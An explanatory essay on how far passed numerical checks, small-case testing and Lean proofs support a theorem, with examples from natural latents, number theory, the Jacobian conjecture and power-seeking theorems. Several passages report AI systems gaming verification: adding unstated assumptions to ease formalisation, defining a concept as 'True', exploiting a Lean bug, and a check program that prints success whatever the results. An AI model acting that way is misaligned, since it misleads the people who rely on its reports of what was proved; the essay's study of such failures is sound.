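The 30-point construction is consistent with the binary searches. For two binary variables, a factor of 2 is provably always enough, so any distribution with a ratio above 2 must have at least one variable with more than two values. Gillen and Harwood's 1.82 may well be the correct maximum for binary variables with even marginals, but neither it nor the recurring 1.838 is the constant for distributions of every size.

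The small cases were a good guide to the most important question in January 2026, which was whether to keep looking for a proof or for a counterexample. Gillen and Harwood had looked for a bad ratio and found none, and the conjecture held in the zero-error case and appeared to hold under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They took this as moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true. A finite constant does exist, but 1.838 is too low by at least 8%, and the bounds still allow a true value nearly four times that figure.

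## What does a passed check say about the cases not tried?

The natural latents conjecture passed its numerical checks and was true, but the resampling theorem was false even though it had passed its check. How much evidence a run of passes gives about the untried cases depends on how the tester picked the tried ones, and is easiest to calculate if the tester picked them at random.

### Passes from random sampling

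Surgeons face the same problem with an operation that has never yet gone badly wrong. If complications occur at a rate π, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for trials with no adverse events. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use 3/n when n is above 30. After 100 operations, the exact limit is 2.95% and 3/n gives 3%.

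If a million random instances of a theorem pass a check, you can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million instances violate it. But a universal theorem is true only if no instances violate it, and the share that do depends on the distribution you sampled from.

If a tester draws distributions over eight cells uniformly, as they might for three binary variables, the chance that a given cell gets a probability below a small number ε is 1 − (1 − ε)⁷, or about 7ε. For an ε of one in a million, that happens in about 7 of every million draws. The switches that refuted the resampling theorem need five cells that small at once, and for five particular cells the chance is about 2,520ε⁵, or 2.5 × 10⁻²⁷. A million passes would correctly indicate that failures are rare under uniform sampling, even though the theorem is false.

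If you instead draw each cell's order of magnitude uniformly between 1 and 10⁻¹², then rescale the cells to add up to 1, lopsided distributions become common. Before rescaling, five particular cells all fall below one in a million in one draw out of 32. The 3/n rule still applies, but it now limits the share of failures among distributions drawn this way.

Assumptions can skew a sample without the tester noticing. In QuickCheck, a programmer states a general property of a program and the tool tests it on random inputs, 100 by default. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, tested the property that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. The tool drew random lists and threw away the unordered ones. All 100 tests passed, but because long random lists are rarely in order, 49 of the lists were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had more than one. For lists with more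 than one element, 19 passes limit the share of failures to about 15%, whereas 100 passes would limit it to about 3%.

Random checks of a theorem about approximate natural latents have the same problem. The theorem's bound is interesting only when the errors are small, and most random distributions have large errors. Lorell's simpler Jensen–Shannon bound can't fail once the original errors add up to more than 0.139 nats, so a fair count of passes would exclude those draws.

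### From passes to a probability

You usually want to know how likely the theorem is to be true, which requires a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when an event has never happened. A uniform prior over the failing share gives an upper limit of about 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 1.9/n.

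Both priors are unsuitable for a universal claim because they give no probability to a failing share of exactly zero, so no number of passes would persuade you that the theorem was true. Under the uniform prior, after 1,000 passes, the probability that the next 1,000 cases all pass is only 1,001/2,001, or about one half.

It makes more sense to give the theorem itself a prior probability, p. Let d be the probability that the check would catch the theorem if it were false. If a true theorem always passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the theorem is true after a pass:

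p / ( p + (1 − p)(1 − d) )

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

If a check would catch a false theorem with probability d, and a true theorem always passes, then a pass multiplies the odds that the theorem is true by 1/(1 − d). That factor is 10 when d is 0.9 but only 1.11 when d is 0.1, so passing a weak check barely changes the odds.

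For random sampling, the probability d of catching a false theorem depends on how often the theorem fails. If it fails on a share f of the draws, n draws give d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, 300 draws are enough for d = 0.95, but with f = 10⁻²⁵, even a billion draws would almost certainly miss the failure.

Suppose you think the theorem, if false, is equally likely to be false in either of these ways. If you start at p = 0.7, 300 passes raise your probability to 0.82. A billion passes also give 0.82, because the extra passes add no information about the rare failures. For the same reason, two runs of the same sampler are not independent checks. Two checks with d = 0.9 have a combined d of 0.99 if they are independent, but little more than 0.9 if they miss the same failures.

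The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a search for violations, because each case depends on the results so far and so isn't an independent draw. The search's value as a test depends on whether the program can get from an ordinary starting point to a violation. With the switches, the ratio of the new error to the old rises by about 1.7 for every tenfold reduction in the rare probability m. A program that adjusts the logarithm of m could follow that slope to a violation that random sampling would never find.

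You can still use the 3/n rule on the starting points. If a search finds no violation from 300 random starts, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of starts would lead it to one. That could mean that no violation exists, or that this program can't reach one.

### Measuring d with deliberate mistakes

To measure d directly, you'd need a collection of false theorems of the kind you are checking, and nobody has one for natural latents. Software engineers often make their own faulty programs by adding small errors to correct ones. They call these programs mutants and count how many a test catches.

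Blanchette and Nipkow did this in *Nitpick* with theorems from Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Their tool, Nitpick, looks for a small counterexample to a claim by turning the claim's negation into a logic problem for a solver. They made 200 mutants from each of 20 collections of theorems by replacing constants and swapping arguments. Nearly all the mutants were false. They gave the tool ten seconds for each mutant.

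| Subject of the theorems | Mutants Nitpick refuted, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Functions | 163 |
| Sets | 151 |
| Lists | 117 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 47 |
| Maclaurin series | 26 |
| Ordinal numbers | 12 |

These counts leave out "potential" counterexamples, which the tool couldn't confirm. With a prior of 0.7, a pass would raise the probability to about 0.93 for a claim about functions and 0.73 for one about Maclaurin series. So d varies widely with the subject, even for the same tool and the same kinds of mistake. Blanchette and Nipkow list real arithmetic, which the Fourier and Maclaurin theorems use, among the tool's weak points. An older Isabelle tool that tries random values could run on only 62 of the Maclaurin mutants, but it refuted 43 of them, more than Nitpick did.

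Mutants are more like slips than deep errors. Blanchette and Nipkow report anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" people first give to a proof assistant are false, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. For a first draft, then, p may be below one half, but d is high for the most likely mistakes, so a quick check is well worth doing. The resampling theorem, by contrast, already had a proof, and its remaining error was one that the check was bad at catching.

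### The small scope hypothesis

Some software engineers test every input up to a small size instead of sampling larger ones. They rely on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up on some small input.

Blanchette and Nipkow give a good example, a hotel lock system that other researchers had already shown to be flawed. Each key card carries an old code and a new one. A card opens a door if either code matches the lock, and the lock then switches to the card's new code. The system should guarantee that once a room's current owner has entered it and found it empty, nobody else can get in. With the search limited to one room and two guests, Nitpick found a counterexample within seconds:

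1. Guest A checks in but doesn't go to the room.
2. Guest B checks in to the same room and waits.
3. A checks in again but opens the door with the first card, which sets the lock to a code on B's card.
4. A leaves a diamond in the room and goes out, and B walks in.

The flaw would exist in a hotel of any size.

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues measured how well checking every small input catches errors. They made between 200 and 300 mutants of each of ten standard programs for handling lists, trees and similar structures, then ran each mutant on every valid input up to a size between 4 and 7. This caught more than 90% of the mutants for eight of the ten programs. In one of the other two, every surviving mutant they inspected behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught it.

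They also compared small inputs with larger ones. For each program, they took all the inputs up to some size, and an equal number chosen at random from all the inputs up to the next size. The complete set of smaller inputs caught more mutants than the random sample for five programs, the same number for three and fewer for two.

The size limit still matters. One mutant of a program for deleting an item from a tree had an error that appears only when a certain loop runs twice. It worked correctly on every tree with up to four nodes, even though those trees exercised every line of the program, but it ran forever on at least one five-node tree.

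Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the experiment on programs that consist of logical rules for a puzzle and leave a solver to find the solutions. Size here is the number of distinct objects in the input:

| Puzzle | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% with 2 objects, 43% with 3, 95% with 4 |
| Stable marriage | 5% with 1 object, 82% with 2, 86% with 3 |
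| Solitaire | 4% with 4 objects, 96% with 6, 97% with 8 |
| Labyrinth | 6% with 6 objects, 7% with 7, 94% with 8 |
| Knight's tour | 0% with 5 objects, 77% with 6, 78% with 7 |

The detection rates jump at a certain input size. In the knight's tour, there are at least 10²² different inputs with up to five objects, and together they catch practically none of the 292 mutants. This is probably because no square board smaller than 6 × 6 has a closed knight's tour, so the right answer on a smaller board is always "no solution", which a broken program can easily give too. Even an enormous number of passes is no evidence for the claim if every case is too small to contain what the claim is about.

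The size needed was fairly predictable, though. It had to exceed the number of objects already named in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule, but never by more than a few.

### Does this carry over to inequalities?

Small inputs reveal program errors because a program is a finite text. Each mistake is in a particular line or rule, and a fairly small input is usually enough to reach it. Many inputs similar to that one tend to fail as well.

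This reasoning also applies well to decision problems with a few states. The power-seeking claims that fail without their assumptions fail on problems with five and eight states. A tester can find these problems by enumeration if the rewards include some extreme ones.

The hypothesis carries over only in part to inequalities about probability distributions. The resampling theorem involves three variables, and two values for each are enough to refute it, as the hypothesis would suggest. But three binary variables still have infinitely many joint distributions, and each probability also has a size, the number of digits needed to write it down. The switches violate the theorem only when m is below about 1 in 386,000. A grid in steps of 1/400,000 would include a violation if cells could have zero probability, but it would also include about 3 × 10³⁵ distributions.

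Random checks can miss a failure even when the inequality is continuous. If the inequality fails by a clear margin at one distribution with no zeros, continuity means it also fails at every distribution close enough to it, so the failing share is above zero. But that region can be so small that random draws will almost certainly miss it.

A tester can learn more from a small number of cases by recording how close each comes to the limit, not only that it passed. At m = 0.01 the ratio for the switches is 3.0, and at m = 0.0001 it is 6.4. Both are comfortably below the claimed limit of 9. But the ratio rose by 3.4 as m fell by a factor of 100, and continuing at that rate on a logarithmic scale would take it past 9 when m is about 1 in 340,000. This extrapolation from two passes predicts the failure quite accurately.

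### Late failures in mathematics

The mathematician Richard Guy collected patterns that hold for small numbers and then stop. His strong law of small numbers is "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." MathWorld's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* gives one of the examples. If straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1 to 5, but 31 for n = 6.

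The five passes were weak evidence because they all had the same cause. The formula gives the number of regions as the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle, while 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the sum of the whole row. Up to n = 5, the row has at most five entries, so the two sums are identical. At n = 6, the row has a sixth entry, so the sums differ.

Pólya's conjecture lasted much longer. In 1919, George Pólya suggested that for every m from 2 up, the numbers from 1 to m with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. For m = 10 there are five numbers of each kind. According to MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture*, Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, Lehman found the first explicit counterexample in 1960, and Tanaka showed in 1980 that the smallest is 906,150,257. So the first 906,150,255 cases all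 pass. Ferguson (2007), in *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function*, notes that Haselgrove's proof applies to infinitely many reversals, so the conjecture fails for infinitely many m.

The Mertens conjecture, a claim about a similar sum, held in every case checked directly, and even its disproof didn't produce a failing case. Each number up to x counts as 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise it counts as +1 or −1, depending on whether it has an even or an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture was that the total always stays between −√x and √x. Odlyzko and te Riele, in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, proved that the total exceeds 1.06√x for some arbitrarily large x, without giving an example. Their proof relied on extensive computation of the zeros of the zeta function rather than the total itself.

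The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as those that take (x, y, z) to three polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of a map, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, no two points very close together go to the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points anywhere go to the same place and another polynomial map undoes the first. Mathematicians had proved this for maps of degree two in any number of variables, and for maps in two variables up to degree 100.

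In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map in full. With u = 1 + xy, its three parts are

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that two points go to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4) the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2, and the three parts are

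−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

Ordinary small-case testing would have had almost no chance of finding this. A map of degree seven in three variables has 360 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Testing random maps would not help, because almost none meet the assumption of a constant determinant. Tao points out that the determinant could have had degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must cancel for it to be constant. (The post gives 1,299, which is an arithmetic error.) Tao explains the cancellation by building the map from the multiplication of a linear and a quadratic polynomial, a structure that no random search would have found.

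It's hard to say how much these cases should worry a tester. Zeilberger (2016), in *Why the Cautionary Tales … Should not be Overstated*, argues against giving them too much weight. They are certainly subject to selection, because a conjecture that fails at n = 6 rarely gets a name, while one that fails at 906,150,257 becomes famous. Mutants are biased the other way because most are crude. The true d for a new theorem probably lies between the values the two collections suggest.

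### When finitely many cases are enough

Some finite checks are proofs. The obvious kind covers every instance in a finite domain, sometimes without listing them. Blanchette and Nipkow describe the puzzle of putting 30 pigeons into 29 holes with no two in the same hole. There are about 7 × 10⁴³ ways to assign a hole to each pigeon, and the solver behind Nitpick establishes in less than a second that none of them works.

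Checking finitely many cases can settle a claim about an infinite domain. A small-model theorem states that if a claim of a certain type has any counterexample, it has one below a known size. One example is the claim "if every A is a B, and some A is a C, then some B is a C". Each thing in the world either is or isn't an A, a B and a C, which makes eight kinds of thing. Whether the claim holds depends only on which kinds exist, so checking the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty combinations settles it, even for infinitely many things. The limit on the number of worlds needed for a match between modal agents works in the same way.

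A partial result of this type exists for stochastic natural latents. For two binary variables, a latent with four values can always achieve the lowest total error, so a search doesn't need to try latents with more. The latent splits the joint distribution into a weighted average of simpler ones, and the total error is, apart from a fixed term, an average with the same weights. Since the two variables have four possible joint outcomes, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that four of these simpler distributions are enough. But the result doesn't limit how many values the observed variables need, so the searches with binary variables couldn't settle the constant C.

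There is no general method for finding how large the tested cases must be to guarantee correctness. Oetsch and colleagues prove that even for simple logic programs without negation, no algorithm can always decide whether passing every test up to a given size guarantees that the program is correct.

If two polynomials in one variable have degree at most 4 and agree at five points, they are identical, so five checks settle every other case. The circle pattern also matched 2ⁿ⁻¹ for five values of n, but 2ⁿ⁻¹ isn't a polynomial, so those matches didn't prove the formula for other values.

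For several variables there is the Schwartz–Zippel bound. Suppose a polynomial of total degree D isn't zero everywhere, and you choose each variable at random from a set of S numbers. The chance that the polynomial comes out as zero is at most D/S. Tao gives the Jacobian determinant of the new map as −2 everywhere. At (1, 1, 1), the matrix of derivatives is

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 25 | 53 | 8 |
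| Second part | 54 | 64 | 12 |
| Third part | −7 | −3 | −1 |

and its determinant is −700 − 1,590 + 2,288 = −2, as it should be.

That point was chosen for convenience, so the bound doesn't apply to it. If you draw x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to a million, a determinant that isn't always −2 will equal −2 with probability at most 18/1,000,000. The probability that it equals −2 on three independent draws is below 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Here d is known, because the degree guarantees that a false identity fails almost everywhere. Checking all 6,859 points of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid would prove the identity, since a polynomial of degree 18 that is zero on the whole grid is zero everywhere. All of these checks require exact arithmetic, which is easy with whole numbers.

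A few checks can also prove some inequalities over distributions. A convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, takes its largest value at a corner of the region. For a fixed Q, D(P‖Q) is convex in P. With Q = (0.9, 0.1), the two corners are P = (1, 0), which gives 0.105 nats, and P = (0, 1), which gives 2.303 nats. These two evaluations prove that D(P‖Q) is at most 2.303 nats for every P. This argument doesn't apply to the resampling theorem, which compares two errors that both change with the distribution.

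A grid can also prove an inequality if you know how fast the quantity can change between grid points. One example is the claim that x(1 − x) is at most 0.26 for every x from 0 to 1. On a grid in steps of 0.01, the largest value is 0.25. Every x is within 0.005 of a grid point and the slope is never steeper than 1, so the true maximum is at most 0.255, which proves the claim. The stronger claim that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25 is also true, but no grid can prove it this way, because the true maximum is exactly 0.25 and leaves no room for change between grid points.

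The theorems about natural latents are difficult on both counts. The slope of entropy is unbounded near zero. The term −x ln x changes by 0.046 as x goes from 0 to 0.01, but by 0.003 as x goes from 0.50 to 0.51. In a bound such as the false 9ε one, both sides shrink to zero together, so the margin vanishes where the probabilities are smallest, which is where the counterexamples were.

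## Are small examples still needed once a proof is machine-checked?

Lorell's Lean proof of August 2026 settled the natural latents conjecture, which no amount of searching small cases could have done. But a person or an AI system still has to translate a theorem into Lean, and testing the translation on a small example with a known answer takes little work.

### What Lean certifies

To formalise a theorem, you write definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean. Lean's trusted core, the kernel, checks that the statement follows from the definitions and a list of axioms, which you can print with a single command. The three standard axioms roughly let you treat statements that imply each other as equal, merge objects that you have declared equivalent, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. If `sorryAx` appears, for instance, part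 of the proof is missing and has been filled with Lean's placeholder, `sorry`.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. For the first question, it describes increasingly strict checks, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. You write the statement in your own file, and Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only the axioms you allow and passes the kernel's check.

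The stricter checks exist partly because Lean has had bugs. In versions before 4.20.0, one proof command could report success without producing a theorem that Lean's kernel had checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

A proof can pass every check and still not mean what was intended. For some problems, the solver must supply an answer as well as a proof, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. Comparator's documentation warns that a solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove in one step that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does.

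### Vacuous theorems

A theorem is vacuous if no object meets its assumptions. For example, no distribution has three outcomes that each have a probability above 0.4, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.2. Any claim about all such distributions is therefore true, since it has no exceptions. Lean would accept a proof that they all have zero entropy, and also a proof that they all have an entropy of 100 bits. Anyone who tries to write down one such distribution will see the problem immediately.

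Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a vacuous theorem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. An early version described N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But zero always counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no positive N could meet the condition. A prover could "solve" the problem by pointing out this contradiction.

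Contradictions can be harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A translation back into ordinary mathematical language seemed faithful, but a review of the proof revealed that two assumptions contradicted each other, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about its order. The project now tests for this automatically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

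That test can only raise a suspicion that the theorem is vacuous, and it requires a proof. A single example that meets all the assumptions proves that the theorem is not vacuous.

For some theorems, constructing that object in Lean takes a lot of work. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved in *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* that certain curved spaces all belong to a known family. Their partial formalisation has about 240,000 lines and relies on about 500 new definitions. It assumes up to 17 results from the literature and doesn't yet include any member of the known family. They consider vacuity the most important failure that Lean's acceptance can't rule out.

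To test their formalisation indirectly, Daura Serrano and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra spend several hours attacking it. The formalisation assumed 48 results at the time, and they asked the model to refute one of them or to prove something stronger than they thought possible. It didn't prove a stronger result, but it found that two assumptions were wrong. One was an accurate translation of a false statement in the literature, and the other was a mistranslation. They now rank constructing the known spaces in Lean above reducing the number of assumptions.

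The natural latents theorem is much easier to test. It applies to any two variables with finitely many values, so two coins are enough to show that it isn't vacuous.

### A proof its author hadn't studied

Lorell published the Lean proof without a prose version and admitted to not having gone over its internals carefully. Lorell called this both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean. Several AI models had looked for exploits in the proof, compared the formal statement with the intended theorem, and reported no problems. One reader wasn't reassured, because a model that reads another model's text may fall into the same frame of mind, including a willingness to cheat.

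Another reader objected that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, which in their experience can happen even when a proof is simple. Someone else could answer this because they had formalised the conjecture themselves, without AI, before Lorell's post appeared. With a little extra code, they derived their own version from Lorell's theorem and ran the result through Comparator, so they no longer had to trust any AI output. But they agreed that the concern was real in general, and said they had seen AI systems add assumptions to make their task easier.

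This happened in the same month with a paper on algebra, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). Its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise the paper, and the model worked on it continuously for eight days. On the second day, the attempt exposed gaps in the paper's arguments that several separate AI reviews had missed. But when the author compared the finished code with the manuscript, he or she found that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions the paper didn't make. Further work removed those assumptions.

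Comparator catches an added assumption because the assumption changes the statement, but it can't catch a mistake in the file you give it. Two people who formalise a theorem separately are unlikely to make the same slip, though they may share a misunderstanding.

Another test is to compare the formal definition's output with numbers already worked out for a small case. For the coin flip X and its noisy copy with a 10% error rate, the deterministic total should be 0.531 bits for a constant latent and 0.469 bits for a latent that copies X. If the formal definition gives 0.368 and 0.325, it is using nats, which is harmless because the theorem compares one total with another. If it gives zero for both, the definition is wrong and the theorem may be trivial.

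Examples can't reveal every mistranslation. Suppose the intended claim is that one constant C works for all pairs of variables, but the formal statement says only that each pair has its own C. The formal statement is far weaker, since C could be whatever ratio that pair has. No example could refute it, because it is true. To catch the error, someone has to check the order of "for every" and "there is". Lorell's theorem avoids this ambiguity by stating a number, 1771, that applies to every pair.

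### Weak and strong redundancy

The later extension to more than two observed variables stated a theorem about the wrong kind of latent. Its author had checked the formal statement and definitions and was satisfied with them, but noticed the mistake while answering a reader who asked which errors the bound added up.

Under weak redundancy, you can determine the latent from all the observed variables but one, whichever one you leave out. Under strong redundancy, you can determine it from each variable alone. The author had meant the strong kind, which is also how Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy.

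With two variables, "all but one" means one, so the two definitions are identical. Every example people had computed for the original theorem would therefore have given the same result under either definition.

Three bits are enough to distinguish weak redundancy from strong redundancy. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let X₃ be their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Take the pair (X₁, X₂) as the latent. Any two of the bits determine the third, and therefore the pair, so weak redundancy holds perfectly. If you know only X₁, you still don't know X₂, and if you know only X₃, you know whether the first two match but not what they are. Each single bit leaves one bit of uncertainty about the pair, so strong redundancy fails by one bit for each variable.

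Mediation holds perfectly, because once you know the pair, nothing about the three bits remains uncertain. In general, the mediation error for three variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, all given the latent. For a constant latent, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. These are the total errors for three possible latents:

| Latent | Total error with weak redundancy | Total error with strong redundancy |
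|---|---|---|
| The pair (X₁, X₂) | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| A copy of X₁ | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| A constant | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The three bits have four possible outcomes, so there are 15 deterministic latents to check, which can be done by hand. With strong redundancy, each has a total error of at least 1 bit. So the bits have a perfect weak natural latent but no good strong one among the deterministic latents.

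The author could have caught the mistake with a short lemma stating that the pair is not a natural latent over these three bits. The lemma is false under the weak definition, so Lean would have rejected every attempt to prove it. The author has since extended the formal proof to strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

### How formal libraries test definitions

Some libraries routinely include such lemmas. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, started by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. An unsolved problem has no proof that might expose a bad translation, so contributors test the definitions instead. More than a third of the collection consists of 2,144 test statements, which work like unit tests in software, and 608 statements that develop basic facts about new definitions. In *Ways to contribute*,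 Google DeepMind asks anyone who introduces a definition to add basic tests for it.

Contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations so far. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition or using the wrong quantifier, and another third came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers and other objects. Many would fail on a very small case:

- One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of x, including powers above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are zero, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Trying x + 1 reveals the problem.
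- A definition of polynomial growth for groups required a count of elements to stay below C × nᵈ for every n from 0 up. At n = 0 the count is 1, but the bound is 0 for any positive d. This excludes even the integers under addition, a standard example.
- One open problem takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a member from each must be composite. The source means large N, but the formal version included N = 1. Both sets are then {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

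Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this kind of search for five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their program looks for specific values that disprove a statement, and it found them 79 times across 13 versions of the collections, some of which overlap. In a separate test, they gave two AI provers 20 problems with proven flaws. Neither prover solved any of the problems as originally written. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

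A small example tests the formal statement only if its values go into the Lean definition itself. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 and 2/0 are both 0, while Python gives −1 for the first and an error for the second. A Python script can therefore confirm a theorem on thousands of instances without testing the formal statement.

### Cases that should fail

Testing a definition only on objects that should satisfy it won't reveal that it is too loose. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists ways in which AI-written formalisations of algebra problems can pass Lean despite having no mathematical content. In one of them, the code defines the problem's central concept as "True". Every object then satisfies the definition, so only testing an object that should fail, like the pair of bits above, exposes the mistake. Nothing satisfies the definition of odd coefficients, so finding that mistake requires an object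 that should pass.

Conclusions also need to be checked against small examples. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, reaches a maximum. One faulty translation omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, and the empty set refutes it. Another reverses two quantifiers. The theorem says there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. The faulty version says only that for each y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is always true because x can be y.

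The reversed version holds for every compact set, so testing it on compact sets won't reveal the error. The function f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, without its endpoints, does reveal it. The function has no maximum there, yet the reversed conclusion still holds, which shows that the conclusion is too weak. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formalisations from a leading AI system changed the meaning in at least one way.

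Tests and human review still miss some errors. *Formal Conjectures* maintainers released a sample of 100 statements, then audited it and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

A surprisingly easy proof is another warning sign. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded that someone who knew the problem first needed to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, judged the proof correct and very short. Erdős had asked this version of the question, but the original paper contains a harder version, which the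 proof doesn't appear to address.

### What each costs

AI has made formal proofs much quicker and cheaper to produce, but they still take more time and money than a small example. The example with three bits takes a few minutes with a pencil, while Lorell's formal proof took about a month. A reader who tried to do the same with Claude Fable gave up after about three weeks, because the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times and it was unclear how much of the result was real. In tests on *Formal Conjectures*, one of the strongest systems cost up to $100 per problem.

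A machine-checked proof is worth the extra work when the doubt is about cases nobody has tried, because examples can't settle that doubt. The false resampling theorem held on ordinary distributions, but a correct attempt to formalise its proof would have failed at the faulty approximation. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes an AI system that formalised seven theorems from two research papers, argues that machine checking matters most when AI discovered the argument.

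It also helps if somebody wrote the formal statement before the proof existed, because nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced the counterexample, and a formal disproof of that earlier statement confirmed the result.

AI has also made examples easier to produce, since a model can write a search program in minutes. But leaving the code unread weakens a numerical pass much more than it weakens a Lean proof. Lean's kernel checks the argument, so you need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. A numerical check has no such verifier, which is why the Claude-written program could print its success message whatever the results. A counterexample from unread code is easier to trust than a pass, because anyone can recompute that one instance separately.

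Even when Lean has checked a proof, you need to know which statement to read. When someone improved Lorell's constant, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the code and confirmed that the proof was complete and used only the three standard axioms. It also found that the theorems provided for other users still stated the old constant, while the improved bound was in the repository under a different name.

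## What does a theorem that passes its checks say about real AI systems?

Numerical checks and Lean proofs both address whether a theorem is true. To learn anything about a real AI system from the theorem, you also need to know whether the system meets its assumptions, and whether its quantities measure what the surrounding prose suggests they do. Computing small cases can't answer either question, because the tester builds every case to meet the assumptions and uses the theorem's own definitions.

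In the power-seeking theorems, for example, counting shuffles of a reward function can confirm that one action is optimal more often than another, but it can't show whether a trained system follows an optimal policy or whether POWER measures what people ordinarily mean by power. Turner and colleagues left extending the results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and they caution in their conclusion that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

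### One situation, two descriptions

Before applying a theorem about MDPs, someone has to decide what counts as a state. In an online discussion of the power-seeking paper, a critic proposed adding a log of the agent's past actions to every state. The log doesn't change the situation being modeled, but different sequences of actions can no longer lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree.

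Suppose an agent twice chooses one of two buttons to press. On the first press, button 1 turns the agent off and button 2 lets it into a hall. If the agent is in the hall, the second press takes it to room A or room B, where it stays. If the agent is off, the second press does nothing.

```
Without a log                With a log

start --1--> off             start --1--> off [1] --1--> off [1,1]
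  |                            |             |
  2                            2             2--> off [1,2]
  |                            |
  v                            v
 hall --1--> A               hall [2] --1--> A [2,1]
   |                            |
   2--> B                       2--> B [2,2]
```

For a very patient agent, the two diagrams give different results:

| | Without a log | With a log |
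|---|---|---|
| POWER after turning off | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER in the hall | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Orders of the final rewards in which turning off is best | 2 of 6 | 12 of 24 |

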